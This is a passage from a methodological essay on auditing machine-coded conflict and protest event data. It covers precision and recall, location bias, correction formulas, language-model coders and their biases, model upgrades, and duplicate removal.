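Their next model also counted protest words in the text of the stories. On test data it had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83. They then ran it on a much larger set, and human coders checked the 6,190 accepted records that were mentioned in at least eleven articles. Only 3,564 of these, about 58 percent, were real protests in the right place and time. Precision measured on one sample may therefore not hold for another, and a widely covered record can still be wrong. The Hong Kong error may partly explain the lower precision, since a Hong Kong protest that GDELT has filed under the UK still attracts many articles, and they contain the protest words that the model counts.

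None of this measures the precision of POLECAT, which uses a different coder. Brandt and Sianan expect translation to be a weak point, because POLECAT relies on Google's software to translate stories in other languages. Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues (2021), in the supplemental appendix to *Human Rights in Space*, cite a test of ICEWS's coder by its maker, Raytheon BBN. In that test, precision was 74.3 percent for stories written in English, but 63.4 percent for those translated from Spanish and 61.7 percent for those translated from French. A forecaster who wants to use POLECAT in French-speaking Africa should audit the French stories separately.

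### Putting events in the right place

Lee and colleagues examined 250 ICEWS stories about protests in China, 250 ICEWS stories about fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and 250 stories about fighting in Syria from a dataset by the Open Event Data Alliance (OEDA). Nine out of ten stories named more than one place. The stories about China contained 614 place names, but only 314 of these referred to places where an event of interest had happened. Other names in the three sets referred to the reporter's city, the home town of someone quoted, or the place a rebel leader was heading for.

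ICEWS used the place name nearest to the action verb. The OEDA software picked a main location for each story based on how often and how early each place name appeared. Both treated each story as having one correct location, although more than 30 percent of the Syrian stories had several.

The resulting errors put too many events in capitals. ICEWS placed over 30 too many protests in Beijing and missed over 30 in Guangdong. Its locations in Congo were correct about 67 percent of the time, with over 20 too many events in Kinshasa and over 30 missing from North Kivu, where much of the war was fought. The OEDA locations for Syria were correct only 31 percent of the time. The software placed four of the events in Pennsylvania, and more than half of the stories had no location.

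Recording events from a distant province as if they happened in the capital is worse for a warning system than the same number of random errors. It raises the capital's count while the province looks calm, and collecting more stories repeats the mistake on a larger scale.

Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate from the surrounding words whether each place name in a story was the event's location. Names that followed "in" or "outside" were often correct, while a name followed by a month usually came from the dateline, the line at the top of a story that gives the reporter's location. The classifiers also used how often the story mentioned the place and whether action words appeared nearby. For one story about a blocked railway in Heilongjiang, ICEWS had recorded the location as Beijing. The three classifiers gave Beijing a 6 to 27 percent probability of being correct, and Heilongjiang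 75 to 98 percent.

Overall, the classifiers judged 73 to 84 percent of place names correctly, compared with 51 to 59 percent for a method that accepts every name. That is a weak baseline, but the classifiers also avoided the strong bias towards capital cities. Stundal and colleagues note that later software by Halterman, trained on 8,000 hand-labelled sentences, goes further by linking each place name to a particular verb.

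Other tests of location have had mixed results. Stundal and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ICEWS gave a location below the national level for 85 percent of events, and 78 percent of those locations were accurate. Together, these figures imply that about 66 percent of all events had an accurate local location. *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence* (Hammond and Weidmann, 2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded conflict datasets. It found a mediocre overall correlation and serious geographic bias at the local level, and suggested that researchers studying local conflict might want to wait for a better method of locating events.

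Stundal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about ICEWS in Colombia. They compared it with records from CINEP, a Colombian organisation that has documented the war with the FARC guerrillas for over 40 years, using regional newspapers, victims' testimony and other sources. For each of 1,116 municipalities, they checked whether each dataset recorded at least one FARC attack on civilians between 2002 and 2009. ICEWS agreed with CINEP in 73.4 percent of municipalities, and UCDP's human-coded data agreed in 78.5 percent. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both datasets, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

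Stundal and colleagues then built statistical models that allow for similar errors in nearby places. For both ICEWS and UCDP, whether the dataset missed attacks in a municipality depended on the municipality's population and how rugged its terrain was. Models based on either dataset predicted the attacks in CINEP's data about equally well. ICEWS drew on roughly 40 sources for these events and UCDP on roughly 20, and the researchers think ICEWS's wider coverage made up for its less accurate locations.

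This is evidence in favour of machine coding, and it comes from a better test than rereading the same stories. But the test was easy to do well on, because one correctly placed record in eight years was enough to put a municipality in the right group. ICEWS could misplace many of its records and still do well. Such errors matter much more in a system that counts attacks in each municipality every week.

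### Running an audit

Anyone forecasting with machine-coded data can do a similar check in a few weeks. The first step is to define a correct record, and the definition should fit the forecast. If the model uses weekly protest counts by province, a record is correct when a protest took place in that province in that week, even if the target field is wrong.

The sample should be stratified, which means dividing the records into groups and drawing some from each. Useful groupings include province, language, event type, and quiet or busy weeks. A simple random sample might contain hardly any records from a remote province, which may be the place that most needs watching. Stundal and colleagues describe an early example by Gary King and Will Lowe, who used software to code 45,000 articles and sorted the events into 157 types. They drew five events from each type that had at least five, and took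 all the events from types with fewer.

A sample of this kind needs weights to give an overall precision figure. Suppose a dataset has 800 records from the capital and 200 from the rest of the country, and the auditor reads 100 from each. If 70 of the sampled records from the capital and 30 of the others are correct, the plain average is 50 percent. But four fifths of all the records are from the capital, so the dataset's overall precision is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent.

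Two people should read each story independently, without seeing the code that the software assigned, because a reader who already knows that the software found a protest may be inclined to find one too. Their agreement can be checked with kappa:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 90 percent of records and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The readers in the GDELT audit by Hoffmann and colleagues had a kappa of 0.896 on 100 records, calculated with a version for more than two readers. When kappa is low, the definition of the event probably needs work before anyone attributes errors to the software.

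Precision comes with a margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* records, of which a share *p* are correct, the usual 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 100 records in a sample of 200 are correct, the estimated share of correct records is 0.5 ± 0.07, or about 43 to 57 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many records, so an auditor who wants a separate estimate for each of twenty provinces will have to accept wide intervals or read many records.

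Recall is harder to measure because the missing events are not in the dataset. Rereading the same news stories will show which events the software overlooked in them, but not which events the news never reported. To find those, the auditor needs an independent list, such as CINEP's records or a local monitoring group's log of protests. If the dataset contains 60 of the 100 protests on the list, its recall is 60 percent, with an interval of about 50 to 70 percent.

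A low score against such a list may reflect gaps in the source text rather than errors by the coder. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2023) reports on a competition in which software had to find and locate battles in Ukraine from Russian and Ukrainian Telegram messages. The organisers compared the results with ACLED's record of battles in the first six months of the full-scale invasion. Even the best system's results correlated only moderately with ACLED's, and the organisers thought the scores could be low because the messages covered the battles poorly.

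### From the audit to a corrected count

Precision and recall together give an estimate of how many events really happened. The estimate starts from unique records, so the duplicates have to go first:

corrected count = unique records × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a province has 200 unique protest records in a month, and the audit found a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6. About 100 of the records are real. Those 100 are 60 percent of the protests that took place, so the total is 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167. Sampling error in the two audit figures alone gives a range of roughly 135 to 205.

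This correction may not improve a forecast. With fixed values for precision and recall, it multiplies every count by 0.83, which leaves trends and rankings unchanged. It helps only when it uses different values for different places, periods or types of event, which is the reason to stratify the sample.

The correction can also go wrong when conditions change after the audit, so an audit from a quiet year is unreliable for a tense one. If foreign reporters arrive and recall rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the real number of protests stays at 167, the dataset will have 150 real records plus the same 100 false ones, for a total of 250. The old correction turns these into an estimate of 208 protests, a false increase of 25 percent.

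The formula also can't correct an event's location. If ICEWS has put Guangdong's protests in Beijing, a national correction scales both counts by the same proportion and leaves the protests in Beijing. A province with no recorded events stays at zero, whatever its recall. And if the monitoring group mostly lists large marches, which the news is also more likely to cover, the audit will overstate recall and the corrected count will be too low.

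### Estimating which records are false

Auditing a sample shows roughly how many records are false, but it identifies only the false ones in that sample. *All that glitters is not gold* (Fritz, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that gives every record a probability of being genuine. It extends the relational event model, which estimates how often each pair of actors interacts from factors such as rivalry or a tendency to retaliate. Razakason and colleagues explain that the standard relational event model is particularly sensitive to false records because it treats every recorded event as real.

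Fritz and colleagues instead assume that two processes produce the records. One generates genuine events and depends on the relations between the actors, while the other generates spurious events, meaning records of things that did not happen. If the two processes produce records for a pair of actors at rates *g* and *s*, then

probability that a record is genuine = *g* ÷ (*g* + *s*)

As a hypothetical example, if a dataset records 1.8 genuine clashes a month between an army and a rebel group and 0.2 spurious ones, a recorded clash between them has a 90 percent chance of being real. If it records 0.05 genuine clashes a month between two allied militias and the same 0.2 spurious ones, the chance is only 20 percent.

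These rates are unknown at the start because nobody knows which records are genuine. The model therefore estimates the missing labels along with the rates, a method called data augmentation. It provisionally labels each record as genuine or spurious, estimates the two rates from those labels, uses the rates to draw new labels, and repeats this many times. Fritz and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, on combat in the Syrian civil war and on records of students being in the same place. According to Razakason and colleagues, the Syrian results showed that ignoring spurious events can distort the estimated effects of factors such as rivalry.

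But the model does not use the text of the news stories or account for events missing from the data. The probability it gives a record depends on how well the record fits the actors' usual behaviour, so the clash between the allied militias gets 20 percent whether it is a coding error or the first sign that their alliance is breaking up. That may be acceptable in a study of a past war, where the aim is to estimate general patterns. A warning system that deleted every unlikely record would risk losing the unexpected events it is meant to detect, so it would be safer to use the probabilities to decide which stories a person should read first.

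## Using language models to code events

A language model reads the stories from which the records were coded, unlike the model by Fritz and colleagues. An operator can prompt a general model with the codebook or fine-tune a smaller one on human-coded events, and can add human review to either.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting takes the least preparation. The operator sends the model a news story with the categories and their definitions, and asks for a code. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) includes a prompt for terrorist incidents that lists nine types of attack and gives five worked examples. The model has to return a probability for each type, with "Unknown" for vague reports. A new category needs only a definition, not a list of every phrase a reporter might use, so gaps like the CAMEO dictionary's lack of roadside bombings are easy to fill.

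Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further on coded stories. The developers of ConfliBERT, a small model for conflict research, added a step before fine-tuning by training it on 33.7 gigabytes of text about politics and violence. Users then fine-tune it for a particular task, such as sorting attacks by type or finding the names of actors. It also has Spanish and Arabic versions. *ConfliBERT* (Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was more accurate than three general models of that year and hundreds of times faster.

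At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per story, using a general model to code a feed of 100,000 stories a day would cost $100 a day, and recoding ten years of the feed would cost $365,000. A small fine-tuned model can filter out sport and business news first, so that the general model reads only stories that may contain an event. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that coding by hand can still be cheaper for a small project.

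Either kind of model can in principle correct most of the older coders' errors. It can use the words around "attacked" to distinguish a prime minister in a debate from one in a fight. Brandt and colleagues designed ConfliBERT's first filter to separate reports of actual violence from historical references and talk of possible conflict. For planned events, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, use a model to record how far each act has progressed, from pure intention to completion. Their system also isolates each event and its two actors before coding anything else, which makes it less likely to assign an attacker to the wrong event. However, they built it for government statements about China, which are less messy than news reports.

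### Scoring well without following the rules

A prompted model may apply the codebook, or it may guess from the category names. The guess will often be right, so it is hard to tell from a test score which the model did. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They asked four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to assign sentences with a marked source and target to one of 15 PLOVER categories.

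One of their examples is an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Announcing the strike is coded THREATEN, carrying it out is coded PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is coded YIELD. A coder that assigns PROTEST whenever the words "hunger strike" appear will get two of the three wrong.

The scores below are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

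| Coder | Macro-F1, 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Older dictionary coder | 0.463 |
| Language models, category names only | 0.457 |
| Language models, short definitions added | 0.574 |
| Language models, examples and rules for hard cases added | 0.633 |
| Specialised system with a decision tree | 0.824 |

Given only category names, the language models did no better than a dictionary. The fuller codebook helped a good deal, and helped even more with the four broad classes many forecasters use, where the score rose from 0.597 to 0.808. The specialised system did best. It checks a story against hand-written statements drawn from the codebook, then uses fixed rules to work out whether an act was promised, done or called off.

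He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording. On 312 examples, 21.2 percent of the labels changed, but accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many labels went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and others went from one wrong label to another. Checking accuracy alone would therefore have missed the effect of the reordering.

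A harsher test swapped the category names, so that the definition of a protest appeared under MOBILIZE and a model following the definitions would label a protest MOBILIZE. The score fell to 0.081. However, the instructions and some of the definitions still used the old names, so the models had contradictory directions, and a human coder might have made mistakes too. When neutral names such as LABEL_1 replaced the real ones, the models still scored 0.519 with the full codebook, compared with 0.152 for models given examples but no definitions, so the models were evidently relying at least partly on the definitions.

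For early warning, the danger is in coding rules that contradict everyday usage. PLOVER counts peacekeepers sent to help as AID, not as MOBILIZE. A model that does not apply this rule would record a military build-up every time a peacekeeping mission deployed. Larger models may well follow such rules better, but He and colleagues did not test any.

### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

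Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, looked at the direction of the errors as well as their number. They had six models sort 1,000 ACLED events from Cameroon and 1,000 from Nigeria into ACLED's six main event types. Half the events from each country involved state forces and half involved other actors. Four of the models were small general models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, were versions of ConfliBERT and Llama that Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned on 81,104 African ACLED events.

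| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Cameroon: battles coded as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Cameroon: attacks on civilians coded as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 62 | 0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 16 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.94 | 0.97 | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 | 3 |

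Gemma sometimes coded battles as attacks on civilians, but never the reverse. In Cameroon, these errors would remove 18 percent of battles and add 62 false attacks on civilians to the 362 real ones, so warning systems using the data would overestimate atrocities and underestimate fighting. Including worked examples in the prompt did not reliably help. With five examples, Llama's errors in the two directions balanced out almost exactly, but Olmo mislabeled 11 percent of battles as attacks on civilians, up from 4 percent.

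Muki and Owolabi also report that every model applied the label "violence against civilians" less often to state forces than to other actors. For AfroConfliBERT in Nigeria the gap was 31 percentage points, which they interpret as bias in favour of the state. But AfroConfliBERT made only 28 errors in 1,000 events. With 500 events for state forces and 500 for other actors, those errors could change the gap by at most 5.6 points, so at least 25 of the 31 points were already in ACLED's labels.

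A fairer measure is the share of real attacks on civilians that a model correctly identifies for each kind of actor. In Nigeria, Mistral's share was 22.5 percentage points lower for attacks by state forces than for attacks by others. AfroConfliLLAMA's was 6.6 points lower, and AfroConfliBERT's was 4 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. In Cameroon, however, Olmo identified a larger share of attacks by state forces than of attacks by others.

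A gap in recall as large as Mistral's can create a false trend in the recorded counts. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of militia attacks and 57.5 percent of army attacks, and there are 100 attacks every month. If the army replaces the militias as the only attacker, the recorded count falls from 80 to about 58, although civilians are in just as much danger. An audit of a language-model coder should therefore measure recall separately for each main type of actor.

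The wording of the summaries also affected the labels. In Nigeria, adding the word "unprovoked" to clear-cut summaries changed 21 percent of the labels across the six models, whereas harmless edits such as "Tuesday" for "Monday" changed about 4 percent. In Cameroon, harmless edits alone changed 12 percent, and "unprovoked" had no clear effect beyond that. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 67 percent change after adding the phrase "violating human rights", comes from four cases out of six, apparently a single event labeled by six models. The Nigerian result is still a reason to worry about the source pool. State media and opposition papers may describe the same clash with different adjectives, and a model that reacts to the adjectives will move events between categories when the mix of outlets changes.

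The gap in accuracy between the general and adapted models is probably exaggerated. The basic prompt for the general models named the six event types but did not define them, and models in He and colleagues' test did much worse without definitions. Muki and Owolabi do not say whether they excluded the 2,000 test events from the 81,104 training events, and a model can score very well on events whose labels it has already learned. All four general models were also very small by 2026 standards.

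The inputs were also easy to code because they were summaries written in English by ACLED's researchers, usually a sentence or two about one event. A researcher who has decided that an event was a battle may write that the two sides "clashed", which makes the category easier to identify. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses the same kind of input for political violence in Pakistan because the original newspaper articles were unavailable. Results from such summaries are better evidence of how well models classify an event once it has been described than of how well they code events from news articles.

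### Raw news in twenty languages

*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recover ACLED's coding from the full text of the news stories ACLED had used as sources. The dataset covers 39,786 events in 20 languages. *LEMONADE* trained models on events from January to March 2024 and tested them on events from April 2024 onwards, which rules out the overlap that may affect the West African results. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

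| Task | GPT-4o, no training on the data | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Event type (25 types) | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| Place, deaths and other details | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Actors | 45.7 | 82.7 |
| Actors absent from the training data | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| All fields together | 58.3 | 78.4 |

Fine-tuning helped most with identifying actors, which the models had to match to a list of 10,707 names. The fine-tuned model had months of examples of how ACLED uses that list, but it was nearly useless on names outside its training data. A different method using GPT-4o did best on those names and scored only 30.4. A warning system must not miss new armed groups, so someone should regularly read the stories whose actors the software cannot match.

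GPT-4o identified event types better than any fine-tuned model in Burmese, Somali and Hebrew, which had little training data. Comparing scores between languages requires care because nearly all the Korean and Japanese events were peaceful protests. A program that gave every event that label would have scored over 98 percent in those two languages.

Fine-tuning on about 200 coded articles was enough for a model to match GPT-4o on all fields together. A team with a narrow focus could code that many in a week or two. But every article in the test came from ACLED's sources and contained a real event. The test therefore didn't measure how often models code irrelevant articles as events, such as a football preview as a battle, which was one of the worst problems with older automated coders.

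Far stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o was released in 2024. There seems to be no published test of the best 2026 models on raw multilingual news with a fixed event codebook, and no comparison of what they cost per correct record. In the nearest evidence, *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) tested eight models on sorting election manifesto statements in 32 languages into 56 policy categories. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right category 44 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 48 percent, both on low reasoning settings. The scheme is hard for people too, as human coders in two earlier exercises matched the official answers only 47 and 60 percent of the time. The results are a weak guide to how well the same models would code news events such as riots.

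### Where to put the human reviewers

The usual plan is to have people check the records about which the model is least confident. Muki and Owolabi tried this with their general models. They first had to correct the models' confidence scores, which were mostly too high. In Cameroon, Mistral then had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 53 percent of events and was right on 81 percent of those. Reviewers would have to code the other 47 percent perfectly to bring overall accuracy to about 90 percent. In Nigeria, Mistral had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 56 percent of events and was right on almost 95 percent of those.

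Another approach is to ask the model the same question in several equivalent wordings and take the majority answer, as *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends. A person can review the stories on which the answers split. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct systematic bias, so Gemma's majority answer would probably still have been wrong on many of those 62 battles.

Both methods miss confident errors, so reviewers also need a random sample of the records that the model labeled with high confidence. They should read the story rather than rely on the model's explanation. When an inserted phrase changed Mistral's label, its stated reasons usually changed too, but they mentioned the phrase only 8 percent of the time.

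### When the model changes

Operators will want to replace a coder when better models come out, and a commercial provider may change or withdraw one without asking them. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports one reassuring early check, which reran GPT-4 on 14 annotation tasks after six months. Average accuracy rose by 0.007, and performance did not change significantly.

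Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many labels change. Li and Fang raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, from 0 to 0.7. Between 24 and 36 percent of the labels changed, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

A more accurate model can also make a particular error more often. In three of the four model families that Li and Fang tested, the stronger model was 10 to 16 points more accurate than the cheaper one. But the stronger models misclassified 60 to 64 percent of statements against economic growth as environmental protection, compared with 38 to 51 percent for the cheaper ones. If a researcher upgraded halfway through a series, measured opposition to growth would fall and measured environmentalism would rise, even if what the parties wrote had not changed.

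The same thing can happen with conflict. Suppose a country has 100 battles and 100 attacks on civilians every month. The old coder mislabels 18 battles as attacks on civilians, roughly Gemma's rate in Cameroon, so it records 82 battles and 118 attacks. The new coder makes no mistakes. In the month of the switch, recorded battles rise by 22 percent and recorded attacks on civilians fall by 15 percent, and the forecasting model treats the change as an escalation in the fighting.

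Recoding the whole archive with the new model removes the jump but can introduce a gradual false trend. Old web pages disappear, so if the operators recode only the stories they can still retrieve, the early years will lose events and unrest will seem to have grown. The model may also recognise groups that were active before its training ended better than groups that formed later, which would make the latest months look quieter than they were. A model trained in 2026 may have learned how a crisis of 2023 turned out, which could affect how it codes an ambiguous story from the crisis's first week. The old codes are therefore worth keeping, like the old releases of a dataset.

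*Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) suggests using one frozen copy of a model throughout. This is possible with open models, but a frozen model falls further behind on new groups and vocabulary every year. Operators will eventually have to switch, and they can measure the effect beforehand by coding a fixed sample with both the old and new models.

The sample should cover different years, languages, event types and actors, and the operators should store the full text, the prompt and the settings. They run the old version twice to see how often it disagrees with itself, then run the new one. The number of changed labels matters less than whether the changes cancel out. Here are two invented upgrades, each tested on 1,000 stories:

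| | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
|---|---|---|
| Battles that became attacks on civilians | 40 | 20 |
| Attacks on civilians that became battles | 40 | 60 |
| Labels changed | 80 | 80 |
| Net change in battles | 0 | +40 |

Upgrade A will add some noise to local counts but should leave the total for each event type unchanged. Upgrade B will create a false rise in battles. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the net change would usually stay within 1.96 × √(20 + 60), or about 18, so a change of 40 is very unlikely to be chance. If the old version coded 300 battles in the sample, the new one codes 340, a 13 percent rise from the same stories. Human readers can code the 80 disputed stories to see which version is closer to the codebook, but the false rise will appear in the data even if the new version is right every time.

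The operators could multiply the old battle counts by 340 ÷ 300 to join the two series. The ratio holds only while the mix of stories resembles the sample, so they would need separate ratios for countries or actors where the two versions differ most. It is safer to run both versions on the live feed for several months and retrain the forecasting model on the new codes before switching off the old version. Live stories also show how the new version handles groups that formed after the operators drew the sample, which the sample cannot test.

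## Removing duplicate reports

Even a program that codes every story correctly will record one protest many times if many stories describe it. The events that get the most coverage produce the most duplicates, so a single attack can look like many. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Radford, 2020) cites a popular blog that had to issue corrections because it relied on GDELT's inflated count of kidnappings.

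### How one event becomes many records

Many duplicates are reprints. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The sample covered all kinds of news, and the share is probably higher among reports of a major attack.

A single article can also produce several records. A program that codes every sentence may record the same clash twice, once from the opening line and again from a later paragraph. If a program pairs every source with every target, "France and Germany condemned Iran and Syria" becomes four records. All four matter for studying relations between pairs of countries, but someone counting condemnations may want only one.

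Later coverage can also create duplicates. News agencies update their stories about a car bombing as details emerge, and newspapers return to it on anniversaries. Wang and colleagues point out that a program reading one sentence at a time often lacks the context to recognise a historic event, so it can record an anniversary article about a massacre as a new massacre.

Follow-up stories can report new events as well as repeat old ones. *On Training Classifiers for Linking Event Templates* (Piskorski, Šarić and colleagues, 2018) gives five records from coverage of the 2017 terrorist attack in Manchester. Only the two that describe the attack are duplicates, since the others describe a police operation, public reactions and a claim of responsibility. Whether records are duplicates also depends on how broadly an event is defined. Radford's reference data list a number of ceasefire violations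 in Croatia in February 1992 as one incident, but analysts using a daily monitoring system would want to count each violation.

### Rules for removing duplicates

| Remedy | Assumption behind it | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count distinct web links | Each article reports one event, and no other article reports it | Counts every reprint; merges the events in a round-up article |
| Keep one record per day with the same actors, action and place | Separate events differ in at least one field, and reports of one event get identical codes | Merges similar protests; keeps copies with coding errors |
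| Group similar articles before coding | Similar text means the same event, and different text means different events | Misses independently written reports; merges routine stories |
| Match records with a trained model | New pairs of records resemble the pairs that people labelled for training | Misjudges unfamiliar kinds of event |

*Event data in forecasting models* (Schrodt, 2015) describes the daily rule as the most common of these then in use. Schrodt and his colleagues had designed it for repeated reports from a single news source.

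Suppose teachers protest over pay, students over tuition fees, and residents of one district over water cuts, all in the same city on 4 May. The software codes all three groups as civilians demanding a change of government policy and lists only the city as the place. It also gives four of the records the wrong date.

| Protest | Records dated 4 May | Records dated 5 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
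| Teachers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Students | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Residents | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The raw count is 40, but the true number of protests is 3. The daily rule keeps one record for each date, which leaves 2. This is close to the true number only because two errors partly cancel out. The rule merges the three protests of 4 May into one, and it counts a protest on 5 May that never happened. Correcting the dates alone would reduce the count to 1.

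These protests differ in who took part. If the software records the group but the dates stay wrong, the count rises to 5, because the teachers and the students each appear on both days. If the group and date are both right, the count is 3. The exact location would also separate the protests, unless all three crowds gathered in the same square. But each extra field introduces its own errors. If one report of the teachers' protest mentions only "demonstrators", the rule may count it as a fourth protest.

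The daily rule also limits how far a count can rise. If ten such groups protest in the city on one day the following week, the rule still leaves one record for that day. The filtered count can therefore completely hide an escalation that the raw count may exaggerate.

### Matching articles and records

Software can measure how similar two articles are by breaking each one into short overlapping runs of words and dividing the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) used this measure, along with another, to put similar articles next to each other for human reviewers. Articles on the same topic often ended up close together even when they were not copies. This grouping saves reviewers time, but software that merged such articles automatically could count protests in different cities as one event.

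Trained neural networks are better than word overlap at finding copies. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) found a clear advantage when it tested several methods on 27,210 historical newswire documents with 122,876 known duplicate pairs. Word overlap may also miss copies that AI has heavily reworded.

Comparing articles before coding can catch duplicates that are no longer recognizable once the software has assigned its codes. *A Novel Method for News Article Event-Based Embedding* (2024) describes two very similar articles about Iranian interference in the 2020 US election. GDELT listed no event in common for them, so a rule that compares only coded fields could not match them.

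Radford trained a model to estimate, from two headlines and their publication dates, whether both referred to the same military incident. In testing, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.45, so its links were nearly always right but it missed more than half of the true links. The test covered only four incidents, and Radford drew the unrelated headline pairs at random, which probably made most of them easy to reject.

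The test also had only five unrelated pairs for every related one, and a live feed has far more. If 1,000 articles arrive in a day, five about each of 200 events, they form 2,000 related pairs and 497,500 unrelated ones. At the same error rates, the model would find 900 of the related pairs and make roughly 450 false links, so its precision would fall to about two thirds. Comparing only articles about the same country would avoid many of these errors. An operator could also send the doubtful pairs to a general language model and have it judge whether two marked passages refer to the same real-world event, using a prompt like the one in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025).

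Adding information, mainly about location, raised the F1 of Piskorski and colleagues' best classifier from 94.7 percent with text alone to 98.6 percent. However, they trained it to find related events, including consequences of an earlier event. Merging every pair it links would therefore count the Manchester attack and the police operation that followed as one event.

In *Mastering the Media Hype* (2021), Zavarella, Piskorski and colleagues tested a modified version of that classifier on the 2011 war in Libya and compared it with grouping similar articles. They used ACLED as reference data. The error below is the root mean squared error for counts by province and period, which measures the typical size of an error but gives extra weight to large ones.

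| Libya, February to November 2011 | Events | Error | Correlation with ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 466 | – | – |
| Software, duplicates left in | 802 | 8.6 | 0.80 |
| Similar articles grouped | 342 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Related records merged | 527 | 4.5 | 0.80 |

Both methods lowered the peaks and cut the error roughly in half, but neither made the counts correlate better with the war's ups and downs. Zavarella and colleagues suspect that poor location data is the reason, because the software placed events in far fewer provinces than ACLED did. A method that relies on location will tend to merge events from several towns if the software puts them all in one place.

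A total close to ACLED's can also be misleading. For the war in Mali, the software recorded 496 events before any merging, against ACLED's 525, but some of the 496 were probably duplicates that made up for events the software had missed. Merging related records reduced the total to 455.

### Whether more sources help

A person who reads ten accounts of a bombing can combine them into one record, using some to fill gaps and discarding others as unreliable. Schrodt argues that additional sources therefore have almost no downside for human coders, but can add noise to automated coding because the software codes each account separately. If it codes each of *n* reports correctly with probability *c*, and the errors are independent, then

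probability of at least one correct record = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

expected number of incorrect records = *n*(1 − *c*)

When *c* is 0.8, three reports give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct record. Increasing the number of reports to twenty barely improves that chance, but raises the expected number of incorrect records from 0.6 to 4.

The daily rule then makes the data less accurate. Suppose the software codes sixteen of the twenty reports correctly and makes a different mistake in each of the other four. The rule reduces the sixteen correct records to one and keeps all four incorrect ones, so precision drops from 80 percent to 20 percent.

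This calculation overstates the harm from exact reprints, because a dictionary coder makes the same mistake in every copy and the rule removes the repeats. The harm comes from edited versions and separately written accounts. Choosing the most common code for each event would remove many of the errors, but only if the software has already grouped the reports by event. Schrodt points out that requiring two sources for every event is a poor substitute, because it favours reprinted agency stories and drops events that only a local paper covered.

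Schrodt also compared ICEWS, which used about 200 sources, with data from a single source, the BBC's summaries of foreign broadcasts. Their weekly counts typically had correlations of around 0.45. He thought this was surprisingly high and a sign that adding many sources brings limited gains. But at that correlation, one set of counts accounts for only about 20 percent of the variation in the other. Stundal and colleagues' results from Colombia support using more sources, because wider coverage there seemed to make up for ICEWS's poor location data.

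### Repetition as a sign of importance

Neither GDELT nor ICEWS was designed to remove duplicates, and Wang and colleagues note that modellers have sometimes treated repetition as a sign of an event's significance. Schrodt had partly defended this practice in 2012, but by 2015 he doubted it would help much. Whether a newspaper runs an agency story depends partly on how much space it has that day. Events in places that already get plenty of coverage are also repeated more. Schrodt contrasts the *Charlie Hebdo* attacks in Paris with attacks in Nigeria, Iraq and Syria around the same time, which killed far more people.

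Forecasters can accommodate both views by keeping an event count and an attention count as separate variables, which would be 3 and 40 for the protests of 4 May. If three protests the following week produce 120 records, the event count stays the same and the attention count triples. A model with only the raw count cannot distinguish this from a tripling of protests.

With both variables, the model can learn from past cases whether extra attention tends to come before unrest. It might, because editors may be responding to something the event codes leave out, such as the size of the crowd. But the attention count needs more care in comparisons over time, because it grows when the source pool does. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) found that ICEWS's monthly totals were fairly steady from 2001, while GDELT's grew exponentially along with the number of stories.

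### Keeping the individual reports

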